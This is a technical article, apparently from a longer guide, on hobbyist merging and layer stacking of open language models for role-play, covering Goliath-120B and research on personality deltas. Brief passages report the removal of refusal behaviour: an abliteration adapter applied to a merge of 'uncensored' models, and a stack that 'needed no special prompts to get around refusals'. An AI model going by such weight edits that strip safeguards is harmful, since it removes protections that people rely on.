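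### How the methods do on public fine-tunes

The TIES researchers mostly merged models they had trained on separate tasks. Hobbyists merge whatever other people have uploaded, and those models often overlap or conflict. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested this situation by merging random sets of public fine-tunes, drawn from twelve per base model, and scoring the results on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the averages over four base models.

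| Method | Pairs that beat the base model | Average change, two parents | Average change, twelve parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% | −0.02 points | +1.02 points |
| TIES | 78% | +0.11 points | +0.13 points |
| Model Stock | 53% | +0.02 points | +0.13 points |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, so picking strong parents doesn't explain the gains from merging many of them. The simplest method gained most, but the comparison isn't quite fair to TIES. After preliminary tests, the researchers scaled the merged delta by 0.1 for TIES and by 1.0 for task arithmetic, so the TIES blend could hardly differ much from the base.

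It is also unclear how far the study supports adding deltas over averaging them. The researchers report giving every delta a merge weight of one, which would make the merge a sum. But they also write that task arithmetic "effectively averages task vectors", and the merged models stayed close to the base as the number of parents grew. Summing near-orthogonal deltas would have moved the models steadily farther from the base, so the winning method may have been close to a plain average. All 16 benchmarks have right answers, so a role-play maker learns little from them about a merged model's prose.

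### Methods in current role-play recipes

Arcee's current list of mergekit methods has grown well beyond these three, and model cards show that makers of role-play models use several of the additions.

Model Stock chooses how far to move from the base toward the parents' average. For N parents whose deltas have an average cosine c with one another, it computes

t = Nc / (1 + (N − 1)c) and θ = tθ_average + (1 − t)θ_base

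The value of t is close to one when the parents' deltas point in nearly the same direction, making the result nearly their average, and falls to zero when the deltas are orthogonal, leaving only the base model. Ten parents with an average cosine of 0.1 between their deltas give t = 0.53. Their average is only 0.44 times as far from the base as each parent is, so the blend is about 0.23 times as far. Makers who want a strong personality from varied parents may therefore get mostly the base model.

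The choice of base can change this. DreadPoor's *Famino-12B-Model_Stock* merges four models on top of Ward-12B-Model_Stock, which is itself a merge. Suppose the four parents and Ward had all moved the same distance from a common ancestor in orthogonal directions. Measured from the ancestor, the parents' deltas have a cosine of zero, and t is zero. Measured from Ward, each delta also includes the same step from Ward back to the ancestor, which raises the cosine to 0.5 and t to 0.8. This looks like agreement among the parents, but it comes only from measuring them all from Ward.

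DELLA modifies DARE so that larger delta entries are more likely to be kept. Hobbyists have used it for large merges. According to Featherless' *Kraken-12B-v0*, EldritchLabs merged 100 fine-tunes of Mistral Nemo this way for creative writing and role-play. The older card of *Carasique-v0.1* gives the instruct model a merge weight of 0.1 and a density of 0.4, meaning that the merge keeps 40 percent of its delta. Rocinante, a role-play model, gets 0.25 and 0.7, so the merge keeps more of its delta and multiplies it by a larger number.

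The Karcher mean extends the midpoint of SLERP to any number of parents. It is the point on a sphere with the smallest total squared arc distance to all of them, and the software finds it by repeated small corrections. Sorihon used it for *Memorable-Dream-12B*, whose parents include other merges. In mergekit, the method takes no base model and works on full weights, so for sibling fine-tunes the result should be close to an ordinary average, as with plain SLERP.

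Some makers combine methods. According to Featherless' *RPBizkit v5 12B Lorablated*, the maker, RicardoEstep, merged 18 uncensored role-play models with a Karcher mean, then added an adapter that holds the changes from abliteration. The adapter's strength was 0.7 in the attention tensors and 0.3 in the feed-forward tensors. Adding it is task arithmetic with one delta and two merge weights. RicardoEstep may have wanted to undo a rise in refusals caused by averaging the 18 models.

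### A recipe read line by line

Nova-Mythra-12B is a typical multi-stage blend for role-play and storytelling. Mergekit can run several merges from one file and use the result of one as a parent in the next. Vortex5, in *Nova-Mythra-12B*, published this configuration:

| Stage | Model named as base | Other models | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hollow-Aether-12B | KiloNovaSynth-12B | sm2f |
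| Second | Violet-Lyra-Gutenberg-v2 | NoctyxCosma-12B | sm2f |
| Third | Tlacuilo-12B | Lunar-Twilight-12B | sm2f |
| Final | none | the results of the three stages above | Karcher mean |

The word "base" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere. In each pair, it marks one of the two models to combine, with no sign that the other descends from it. If a recipe applied task arithmetic to such a pair, it would compute

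θ_A + λ(θ_B − θ_A) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

which is a weighted average. But the pairs use sm2f, a custom method that doesn't appear in Arcee's list. The card gives neither its formula nor any merge weights, so nobody can tell from it how much of each parent survives, or repeat the merge without Vortex5's code.

Each stage stores its weights in bfloat16, so the intermediate models are rounded before they are merged again. The final stage repeats its corrections until they fall below 0.000000001, which is far finer than the rounding of the saved weights, or stops after 1,000 rounds. Each pair takes its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, from the model named as base, and the final blend takes it from NoctyxCosma. The chat template, which marks who is speaking, is set to "auto", so the merge uses the most common format among the parents.

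The card describes the finished model as suitable for long narrative worlds, character-focused interaction and drafting scenes, but doesn't explain what any parent is for. "Gutenberg" in one parent's name suggests training on published fiction, so one could guess that it was included for its prose. Vortex5 also doesn't explain the pairing, report any tests or mention discarded versions.

Vortex5's other model cards vary in what they disclose. The *Stellar-Witch-12B* card lists a custom method with settings called "prose" (0.55), "gravity" (0.68) and "adherence" (0.58). The names suggest that style and obedience can be adjusted separately, but the card doesn't define what the numbers do to the weights. The *Scarlet-Eclipse-12B* card gives more explanation, saying that the method moves a base model along a weighted "consensus direction" of its parents. The *Shining-Prism-12B* card names three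 parents and "a custom method" but shows no configuration.

### Merges of merges

At least one parent of Nova-Mythra is itself the product of several earlier merges. Featherless' *NoctyxCosma-12B* lists six parents, including Harmony-Bird and Scarlet-Eclipse. Vortex5 made Scarlet-Eclipse from Crimson-Twilight and Harmony-Bird, with a third model as the base. According to Featherless' *Crimson Twilight 12B*, Crimson-Twilight came from several stages of nearswap (which interpolates where two models' weights are similar), SLERP and Karcher means, and one of its ingredients was Moonlit-Shadow. According to FriendliAI's *Moonlit Shadow 12B*, Moonlit-Shadow is also a merge, which used Model Stock to combine many role-play models on top of Mistral Nemo Instruct.

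If every stage down this line were an equal average, NoctyxCosma would make up 1/6 of Nova-Mythra and Scarlet-Eclipse 1/36. Crimson-Twilight would contribute at most 1/72, or 1.4 percent, and the fine-tunes inside Moonlit-Shadow far less. Harmony-Bird is merged in by two routes, so it could contribute 1/36 + 1/72, or about 4 percent. The custom methods may give very different shares, and the same ancestor may also appear in other branches. Still, a reader can learn little from the names on a family tree like this about what remains of each model in the final weights.

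Shared ancestors also make published merges less independent of one another. *Wicked-Nebula-12B* reuses Hollow-Aether and Lunar-Twilight, two of Nova-Mythra's six parents. Wicked-Nebula was then merged into Stellar-Seraph, according to Featherless' *Stellar Seraph 12B*, and Stellar-Seraph is the base of Stellar-Witch. If users found that both Nova-Mythra and Stellar-Witch wrote atmospheric prose, both models could have inherited the style from the same few fine-tunes, so the two findings would not separately confirm that merging produces it.

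### Choosing a recipe

Merging takes so little compute that a maker can try many recipes and keep one. In its mergekit instructions, Arcee suggests uploading a merge once its maker is "happy with" it. The parents of *MN Sappho n 12B* include two earlier models from the same series, "j" and "g3", and a later one, "n2", went into Hecate Chthonia. The lettering suggests many attempts, but the model cards don't record how many there were, how many failed or how the ones to keep were chosen.

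Published merges are therefore probably a selected sample. Suppose a maker tries 20 equally good recipes and rates each from a few conversations. The ratings will differ by chance, and if those differences follow a bell curve, the best rating will average 1.87 standard deviations above the true quality. With 100 recipes, it will average 2.51. The maker will sincerely believe that the winning recipe is special. If the recipes do differ in quality, selection will also find better ones, but separating the two effects requires a new test of the winner. A blind comparison on new prompts would be enough.

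A collection of well-written blends also leaves out the failures, so it can't show what share of recipes produces good writing. The study of public fine-tunes avoided this problem by sampling at random, and about half of the pairs merged by task arithmetic failed to beat their base model. No comparable random sample exists for style. Such a sample would test the idea that deltas carry character predictably much better than any number of popular models.

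Ilharco and colleagues started with T5 models fine-tuned for four text-classification tasks and found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face. They tried adding each checkpoint's delta to these models, then chose the best checkpoint and λ on held-out data. The average score on a separate test rose from 78.1 to 78.6. Such a small gain from hundreds of candidates suggests that most of them had little to add.

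Software can also run the search. Goddard and colleagues describe evolutionary merging, which Akiba and colleagues introduced in 2024, and mergekit now includes tools for it. *EvoGM* (2026) compares its own search method with two others. One uses covariance matrix adaptation to look for good merge weights:

1. Draw a set of recipes at random, each a list of merge weights.
2. Merge the models for each recipe and score the results on validation data.
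3. Shift the distribution toward the best recipes, including combinations that work well together, such as a high merge weight for one parent and a low one for another.
4. Draw new recipes from the shifted distribution and repeat.

The other is *PSO-Merging* (2025), which uses a particle swarm, a set of candidate models that move through weight space. At each step, every candidate moves partly toward the best point it has found and partly toward the best point any of them has found. Neither method needs gradients, so the score can be anything software can compute.

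*SimMerge* takes a cheaper route and learns to predict from similarities between the parents which merging method will work best.

Automatic search is difficult to use for role-play because good prose is hard to score. A mathematics benchmark has right answers, but prose needs a judge, usually another language model, and the search will exploit that judge's biases. If the judge favours long replies or ornate descriptions, hundreds of rounds of selection will produce them. A hobbyist who reads the outputs has biases too, but gets through far fewer candidates.

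Besides choosing merge weights, evolutionary search can look for the best path through the layers of several models. Goddard and colleagues describe this version, which leaves every model weight unchanged and produces a kind of layer stack.

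## Stacking layers from different models

The recipe for a layer stack lists ranges of layers from one or more parents, and the software copies those layers unchanged and stacks them in a new model. Mergekit calls this method passthrough, and hobbyists call the result a frankenmerge. Goddard and colleagues describe the products as models "of unusual size" because they usually have more layers than any parent. The method doesn't average weights, so it can't dilute a parent's delta. But it places layers next to ones they weren't adjacent to in training, and the larger model needs more memory and compute to run.

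### Why a layer can read another model's output

A language model of this type holds one vector for each position in the text. Every layer reads that vector, computes a change and adds it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector that reaches layer ℓ, and f_ℓ stands for the layer's attention and feed-forward computations. The layer adds its result to h_ℓ and passes on the sum, a running total that researchers call the residual stream. The layer's input and output can therefore be very similar. For example, if h_ℓ has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine between input and output is 0.995. If the same layer then runs a second time, its input is almost the same as it was the first time.

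The developers of the open *Yi* models (2024) measured this similarity in the middle layers they wanted to duplicate and found cosines close to one. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the layers of trained models without changing any weights. The middle layers were surprisingly uniform, while the first and last ones differed from them. On some kinds of problem, the models still worked when the researchers skipped middle layers or ran them in a different order. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) concludes that if a model can do without a middle layer, it can probably also tolerate running that layer twice, which matters for stacking.

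Layers from two different models must also use the vector's coordinates in the same way. Fine-tunes of one base model probably do, for the same reason that averaging them works, but layers from unrelated models would probably process each other's output incorrectly.

Even closely related layers may not fit together perfectly. Each additional layer makes another change to the vector passing through the stack, so the final layers receive a vector that has been changed more times than any they received in training. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that simply repeating layers pushes the vectors outside their normal range.

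### Goliath's 137 layers

The best-known layer stack is Goliath-120B, which the hobbyist alpindale released in November 2023. It combines Xwin and Euryale, two 80-layer fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Its model card, *Goliath 120B*, lists nine layer ranges. Mergekit counts layers from zero and excludes the end number, so "0, 16" means layers 0 to 15.

| Parent | Range on the card | Layers copied | Number of layers |
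|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin | 0, 16 | 0–15 | 16 |
| Euryale | 8, 24 | 8–23 | 16 |
| Xwin | 17, 32 | 17–31 | 15 |
| Euryale | 25, 40 | 25–39 | 15 |
| Xwin | 33, 48 | 33–47 | 15 |
| Euryale | 41, 56 | 41–55 | 15 |
| Xwin | 49, 64 | 49–63 | 15 |
| Euryale | 57, 72 | 57–71 | 15 |
| Xwin | 65, 80 | 65–79 | 15 |

Xwin supplies 76 layers and Euryale 61. The total of 137 exceeds 80 because the ranges overlap. At each of the eight seams, the vector goes back to an earlier depth. For instance, it leaves Xwin's layer 15 and enters Euryale's layer 8, although layer 16 came next in training. The first seam goes back eight layers and the other seven go back seven each, which gives 80 + 8 + 49 = 137.

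The recipe also leaves out a few layers, such as Xwin's layer 16 and Euryale's layer 24. In the Hugging Face discussion *Goliath-123b using same layer ranges as WinterGoliath-123b?*, a user wondered whether alpindale had thought the end number of each range was included. That would explain the gaps, because Xwin's ranges would then join exactly (0 to 16, 17 to 32 and so on). Another hobbyist, llmixer, built a similar stack without the gaps. Its perplexity seemed higher than Goliath's, so llmixer suspected the omissions might help. However, llmixer had checked the new model only briefly. Where one parent's layer is missing, the stack includes the other parent's layer from the same depth, which may be why the gaps did little harm.

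On the card, alpindale says that both the Vicuna and Alpaca prompt formats (chat templates) work, but that Vicuna should work best because the first and last layers come mainly from Xwin. The card reports no test of this reasoning, but it fits the finding that the outer layers differ from the middle ones, since the early layers have to process the template's markers and the late layers have to produce text in the expected pattern.

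### What tests found in Goliath

Goliath became popular for its prose, but the most detailed hobbyist test found a larger gain in following commands. ChuckMcSneed, who also makes merges, designed that test, the *NeoEvalPlusN benchmark*, to measure both. It runs with almost no randomness in the output. Eight points are for following commands. For five of them, the model must carry out a task while the user sends it distracting text. The other three depend on a familiar mathematics trick, reworded so that the answer requires only careful reading. Fourteen points are for writing: six poems, which must be coherent and rhyme, and eight explanations in a particular style or a character's voice.

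Goliath scored 12 of 14 for writing, against 10.75 for Xwin and 8 for Euryale. For commands, it scored 6 of 8, against 3 and 2. ChuckMcSneed ran each test once and graded the writing personally. Repeated tests moved the style score by up to one point and the poem score by up to half a point, so Goliath's lead over Xwin in writing could be noise. ChuckMcSneed also thinks the test underrates Xwin. Goliath's total of 18 differs from the 17 in an earlier table by ChuckMcSneed, in *WinterGoliath-123b*.

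The choice of parent models may matter more than how they are merged. In *[Theory] Why Venus failed and Goliath is good*, the same tester compares Goliath with Venus-120b, another large merge, and argues that Venus wrote less well because its parents did. Venus scored 8 for writing, the same as Euryale, its best parent, while the other two parents scored 7.25 and 4.75. Two merges are too few to establish a rule, but the result shows that building a 120-billion-weight model doesn't guarantee better prose.

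Goliath looks weaker on an independent benchmark. NC Bench's *Goliath 120B via OpenRouter* repeats each scenario ten times and reports scores of 74 percent for logic, 65 percent for language, 50 percent for mathematics, and 25 percent each for creative writing and following rules. The low creative writing score is surprising given Goliath's reputation, but the categories may differ in difficulty. We would need scores for Xwin and Euryale on the same scenarios to tell whether stacking lowered Goliath's results.

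Goliath also makes strange errors in spelling and copying. NC Bench (2024) records a run in which a user pasted a German message about a friend's kittens. While repeating the message, Goliath broke off the word "mittbekommen" ("heard about", misspelled by the friend) after six letters and inserted "Bevölkerungsdruck", which means "population pressure". It then continued copying correctly and fixed another of the friend's typing errors, so the fault looks like a brief failure in choosing the next piece of text.

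Users discussing Goliath's layer ranges knew of its "spelling mistake problem" and said that WinterGoliath, a similar stack without the missing layers, didn't have it. But missing layers can't be the only cause of typos in stacked models, because a stack of Llama 3 with no missing layers also produces them.

### Stacking a model with itself

Goliath differs from Xwin in two ways: it has more layers and a second parent. A stack made from copies of one model adds only layers. ChuckMcSneed separated the two changes for Goliath's parents, as described in *Premerge-XE-XE-123B*. He first extracted Euryale's changes as an adapter and added them to Xwin, which gave a blend with the usual 80 layers, and then stacked that blend with itself in Goliath's style. ChuckMcSneed also did the reverse, adding Xwin's changes to Euryale. The table compares these models with two other self-stacks on the same benchmark.

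| Model | How its maker built it | Commands (of 8) | Writing (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin | Fine-tune | 3 | 10.75 |
| Euryale | Fine-tune and merge | 2 | 8 |
| Goliath | Stack of Xwin and Euryale | 6 | 12 |
| Xwin with Euryale adapter | Blend at normal depth | 7 | 11 |
| Premerge-XE-XE | Self-stack of that blend | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Euryale with Xwin adapter | Blend at normal depth | 5 | 11 |
| Premerge-EX-EX | Self-stack of that blend | 5.5 | 13.25 |
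| miqu-1-70b | Fine-tune | 5 | 10 |
| miqu-1-120b | Self-stack of miqu | 2 | 12.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | Pretrained model | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Dicephal-123B | Self-stack, apparently of Llama 2 70B | 1 | 4.5 |

Blending Euryale into Xwin without adding layers raised the command score from 3 to 7, a larger gain than Goliath's, but barely changed the writing score. All four models made by stacking a model with itself scored 1.5 to 3.25 points higher on writing than the originals, but on commands two scored slightly higher and two scored lower. Judging by these scores, Goliath's gain on commands probably comes from combining two different models, and any gain in writing from its extra layers.

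The evidence is weak, though. If stacking had no effect and each writing score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still rise one time in 16. The grader also knew which model had written each answer, and a grader who expects a 120-billion-weight model to write well might easily give it an extra point.

Miqu is a leaked 70-billion-weight model that the hobbyist wolfram attributes to Mistral AI. Wolfram stacked it with itself to make miqu-1-120b, and with lzlv, a merge of Llama 2 fine-tunes, to make *miquliz-120b-GGUF*. The second stack uses the same nine layer ranges as Goliath, with miqu in place of Xwin, and its model card confirms the total of 137 layers. The card recommends the Mistral prompt format, which matches miqu, the parent that supplies the first and last layers.

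ChuckMcSneed tested a later version, miquliz-120b-v2.0. It scored 7.25 of 8 for style, while the miqu self-stack got full marks. Miqu alone had scored 6.25 and lzlv 5.75, so a second character wasn't necessary for the gain. (ChuckMcSneed changed the poem test between the two stacks, so their poem scores aren't comparable.)

The second parent's influence was easier to notice in the stack's manner. In the discussion *Performance*, ChuckMcSneed reported that miquliz avoided aggression less than the self-stack did, and moralized or forced a cheerful tone less often. It also needed no special prompts to get around refusals. Miquliz's maker suggested the self-stack for precise work and miquliz for creative writing, even though the self-stack had the better style score. Both had some trouble with repetition.

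Repeating a model's own layers can change its manner, even without layers from another model. mlabonne's *Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct* stacks seven overlapping ranges of 20 layers from Llama 3 70B, for a total of 140. The model card recommends it for creative writing and praises its style, but also describes it as "quite unhinged", with typos and a tendency to use capital letters. It struggles with other tasks. In the discussion *Attention, stupid question*, a user compared it with the original 70-billion-weight model and found its style and personality different. A reply there suggests that the extra processing refines creative output but can harm reasoning, and that the method usually works poorly on small models.

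Every layer of this stack is an exact copy of a layer in the original model, so its weights contain nothing from any other model. If the change in personality is real, it must come from running layers more than once, and a difference in character between a merge and its parent doesn't have to come from a parent's delta.

*Miquella 120B* repeated Goliath's recipe with miqu in place of Xwin, and an early version scored only 3.5 of 22 on ChuckMcSneed's benchmark. The model's maker later rebuilt it because of a fault in the converted miqu weights, so the low score may have nothing to do with stacking.

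### Experiments with repeated layers

Running a block of layers twice is equivalent to adding an identical copy after it, so research on looping applies directly to self-stacks. Most of this research measures reasoning. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) reports that duplicating a block of seven middle layers in a version of Qwen2-72B, without changing any weights, put it first on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in mid-2024. David Noel Ng chose the block using only difficult arithmetic and questions about emotions.

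Ng's sequel, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeats the search on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. He ran thousands of arrangements on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 social scenarios, then retested 397 of the best on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotional score by 0.095 and the arithmetic score by 0.018. Repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33 raised them only slightly more, by 0.101 and 0.028.

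The emotional gain may be less reliable than it looks. When Ng tested single repeated layers on the 16 original scenarios, the best gain he reports was only 0.013, far below layer 33's gain on the larger set. He also picked the winners from 397 candidates using the same questions that supply their final scores, which favours candidates that scored well by chance. And the scenarios test whether a model understands feelings, so they are weak evidence of its own tone.

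Ng found that repeating the middle layers worked best, while repeating the earliest or latest layers harmed the model. To find out why, he compared the model's internal vectors for a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. From roughly layer 10 to layer 50, a sentence resembled its translation more than it resembled the other sentence in its own language. Near both ends, the language mattered more. Ng argues that the middle layers share a common format, so an earlier layer can use a later layer's output. Four sentences are a small sample, but the pattern would also explain why Goliath works at all, since the models it combines are joined in the middle layers.

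In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) instead report frequent gains from duplicating the initial layers once or twice. They duplicated only the attention part of each layer, not the feed-forward part, so the results may not conflict.

Automated searches have produced arrangements similar to Ng's. In *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025), a program chose layers from three models. It took most of the early layers from one model and mixed in layers from the others further up. When the program had only one model, the repeated layers came after layer 15. Both resulting models beat their source models by more than one percent on MMLU.

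Extra layers also have to improve a model enough to justify the added computation. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) points out that running m of a model's N layers a second time multiplies the computation for each piece of text by (N + m)/N. By the same arithmetic, Goliath needs 137/80, or about 1.7 times, as much computation as either parent. Sukthanker and Cameron repeated nine of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers without further training. The model's score on school mathematics rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent, which could be chance (p = 0.06), and its score on harder problems rose from 76.0 to 76.6 percent. The larger Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the model with repeated layers and did significantly better on the harder problems.

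Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models with and without a loop on the same data. Only the smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, clearly benefited, scoring 48.3 percent with the loop and 44.2 percent without it. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights did not improve significantly. Forcing the smallest unlooped model to stop reasoning and answer before it ran out of space raised its score to 54 percent with no extra computation per token, though the looped model still scored higher when both used this rule. A fair test of Goliath's prose would give Xwin the same computing budget, for example by letting it write several replies and keeping the best.

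Where each parent's layers sit in a merged model can affect its writing, even when the model is no larger than its parents. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) took the lower layers from an instruct model and the upper ones from its pretrained version, and tried every possible split. They used 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 and generated ten outputs for each of 500 prompts per task. The outputs generally differed more in meaning as more of the upper layers came from the pretrained model. In Llama 2's stories, 25 of the 31 splits also gave more varied wording than either parent. However, incoherent stories would vary too, and the researchers measured quality only for translation and summaries.

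### Training the stack, and current use

Developers who want a larger model usually continue training after stacking, a method known as depth up-scaling. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) describes the best-known case, which starts from a model with 32 layers:

1. Copy the whole model.
2. Remove the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy.
3. Place the copy's remaining 24 layers on top of the original's 24, for 48 in total.
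4. Continue pretraining until the layers work together.

Without step 2, the last layer would feed straight into the first, which was trained to process newly read text. Removing 16 layers brings the two sides of the seam closer in depth, but the vector still goes back 16 layers, about twice as far as at any seam in Goliath. SOLAR's developers found that performance fell after stacking and recovered quickly with training. Goliath was not trained after stacking, so any mismatch at its eight seams remained.

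Depth up-scaling is still in use. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a 48-layer model built by duplicating layers of a smaller one and training the result. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) uses SOLAR's method as a baseline for newer variants.

Hobbyists also still stack layers without training, though recent examples mostly repeat layers from a single model. Ng has published four versions of Qwen3.5-27B with one to eight repeated layers, and his posts prompted Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%*, which scans 667 arrangements in small models. *Test-Model-4-105B*, an undated role-play experiment by bruhzair, combines stacking with ordinary merging by enlarging five Llama 3 models from 70 to 105 billion weights each and then merging them. Goliath has become harder to try. No provider has offered it since 30 May 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that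 connects users to hosted models, according to its *Goliath 120B* listing, but anyone with enough memory can still download the weights.

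## How tone and personality change with the merge weights

A layer stack copies whole layers, so its maker cannot slightly reduce one parent's influence on tone or personality. Averaging models or adding deltas should allow this, because the merge weight can take any value. Three research teams tested whether tone changes with the merge weight, using parents they had trained to differ in one known respect. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, studied personality traits such as agreeableness. The other two teams studied features of style such as formality and politeness.

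### Ten personality deltas

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organized and reliable), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). Sun and colleagues used 100,000 dialogues, with 10,000 for the high end and 10,000 for the low end of each trait. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the ten sets, then subtracted the original model's weights from each result to get ten deltas, such as "high extraversion" and "low extraversion". Each fine-tune took about 40 minutes on two data-centre GPUs.

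The researchers first scored the models with an interview based on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire on which people rate themselves. Language models rate themselves unreliably, so the researchers asked the items as open questions, told the model to imagine being a real person, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Ten people also rated a sample of 400 answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with one another and 0.92 with GPT-4o's. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) GPT-4o therefore seems to be a fair stand-in for a human rater. But the interview measures only how a model describes itself, and a character can call itself outgoing and still behave stiffly in a scene.

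The second measure is based on word choice. Each model wrote a 300-word self-introduction, and a program called LIWC-22 counted words in categories such as politeness, sadness and certainty. The researchers picked five categories for each trait, rescaled their scores to between 0 and 1, and averaged them.

This measure is probably noisy. The agreeableness score combines polite words and positive tone with negative emotion, and the published formula doesn't reverse-score any category, so angry words would raise the score along with kind ones. The extraversion score has a similar problem because it averages tentative language with confident language. If the researchers used the formula as printed, low correlations on this measure may partly result from these flaws.

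The interview scores of the ten fine-tunes, before any merging, show how far each trait could move.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-trait fine-tune | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Original instruct model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low-trait fine-tune | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

The instruct model was already agreeable and fairly calm. Training could raise its agreeableness by only 0.45 points but lower it by 2.91, and could raise its neuroticism by 1.81 but lower it by only 0.37. A hobbyist who starts from an assistant therefore has much more room to make it nastier or more anxious than to make it kinder or calmer.

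### One trait at a time

Sun and colleagues then used task arithmetic to add each delta to the instruct model at 20 merge weights from 0.1 to 2.0, producing 200 merged models. A weight of 1 reproduces the fine-tune, lower weights give models between the instruct model and the fine-tune, and higher weights go beyond the fine-tune.

For each trait, the correlation between the merge weight and the interview score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with only 3.0 to 4.2 for a rival method that raises or lowers the activity of selected neurons while the model runs. The models' ability to follow instructions stayed about the same over the whole range of merge weights. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

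The change was also visible in the writing. With the low-agreeableness delta at a merge weight of 1, the model wrote that it was "only interested in people who can help me". At a weight of 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game" and included a threat to discard the reader like trash.

These two samples differ much more than their scores do. The low-agreeableness fine-tune already scored 1.33, so doubling the merge weight could lower the score by only about 0.2 before it reached the bottom of the observed range. The high-openness fine-tune already had the maximum score of 5.00, so its score could not rise. The questionnaire scores therefore change little beyond a merge weight of 1, even though a reader would immediately notice the difference in the text.

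A correlation above 0.9 supports the claim that more of the delta reliably gives more of the trait, but it doesn't mean that equal steps in the merge weight produce equal steps in personality. For example, the square root of a number between 0 and 1 rises steeply at first and then flattens, yet its correlation with the number is 0.98.

### Five traits at once

A role-play character needs several traits at once. Sun and colleagues merged all 32 combinations of five traits, each set to its high or low end, using the same merge weight for all five deltas in a merge. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.4, which gave 128 models per method. They went no higher because the models began to follow instructions less well when the five weights added up to more than 2.

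For comparison, they prompted the original model with five adjectives per trait, strengthened with "very" or softened with "a bit". The table gives the average correlation between the intended and measured strength of the five traits.

| Method | Interview, Llama | Word choice, Llama | Interview, Qwen | Word choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with adjectives | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
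| Changing neuron activity | 0.429 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |

Prompting did clearly better than merging in the interview. In word choice, DARE scored slightly higher than prompting on Llama (0.304 against 0.289) but much lower on Qwen, so merging has no general advantage in word choice.

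When the researchers instead gave Llama longer trait descriptions written by ChatGPT, the interview correlation rose to 0.888, but the word-choice correlation fell to 0.194. This is plausible, since a model that has just been told it is very outgoing can repeat this in an interview more easily than it can write like an outgoing person.

The drop in correlation from above 0.9 with one delta to 0.575 with five does not establish interference, although Sun and colleagues explain it that way. The five-delta experiment also used a much narrower range of merge weights, which lowers a correlation even if nothing interferes. Suppose a score rises in a straight line with the merge weight and has the same random scatter in both experiments. If low-trait deltas count as negative, the range shrinks from between −2 and 2 to between −0.4 and 0.4. That alone would lower a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.43,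 though this is only a rough estimate because real scores flatten near the ends of the scale. The narrower range also makes the comparison with prompting uneven, because the prompts went up to "very" while the merges stayed weak. A fairer test would measure the correlation for one delta at merge weights of 0.1 to 0.4, then add the other four and see how much it falls.

Still, the lower figure is more relevant for hobbyists. Averaging three to ten parents equally gives each delta a merge weight between 0.33 and 0.1, about the range tested here. At those weights, the recipe only loosely predicts the blend's personality.

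Dropping half the entries with DARE raised the interview correlation of task arithmetic for four of the five traits on Llama and for all five on Qwen. The researchers think dropping entries reduces interference between overlapping deltas. However, DARE leaves the expected sum at every weight unchanged, so it isn't clear why the traits should become easier to control. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers compared five drop rates by how well the traits followed the merge weights, while plain task arithmetic had no drop rate to tune.

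TIES alone did poorly on Qwen, but adding DARE brought it almost level with task arithmetic. This fits the earlier calculation, in which DARE's random dropping leaves fewer sign conflicts for TIES to resolve.

### An extroverted Beethoven

The experiment closest to hobbyist practice combined a trait with a character. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same instruct model to play historical and fictional characters, including Beethoven, and then merged in a personality delta with DARE:

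θ = θ_base + 0.6τ_Beethoven + 1.4τ_high extraversion

After merging, the Beethoven character's extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9. When the interviewer asked whether he was sometimes shy, the original character said yes and recalled feeling isolated as a child. The merged character answered, "Shy? Me? I am not shy," and called himself a genius and a master of his craft.

The recipe both adds extraversion and weakens the character. The instruct model scored 2.80 on extraversion, so weakening the character delta might raise the score a little by itself. If the original character had a merge weight of 1 and the score changes linearly with the weight, reducing the weight to 0.6 would raise the score from 2.4 to about 2.56. Most of the increase must then come from the extraversion delta. The plain high-extraversion fine-tune scored 4.48 with that delta at a merge weight of 1. Beethoven scored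 lower even at 1.4, presumably because the character delta still made the model more reserved.

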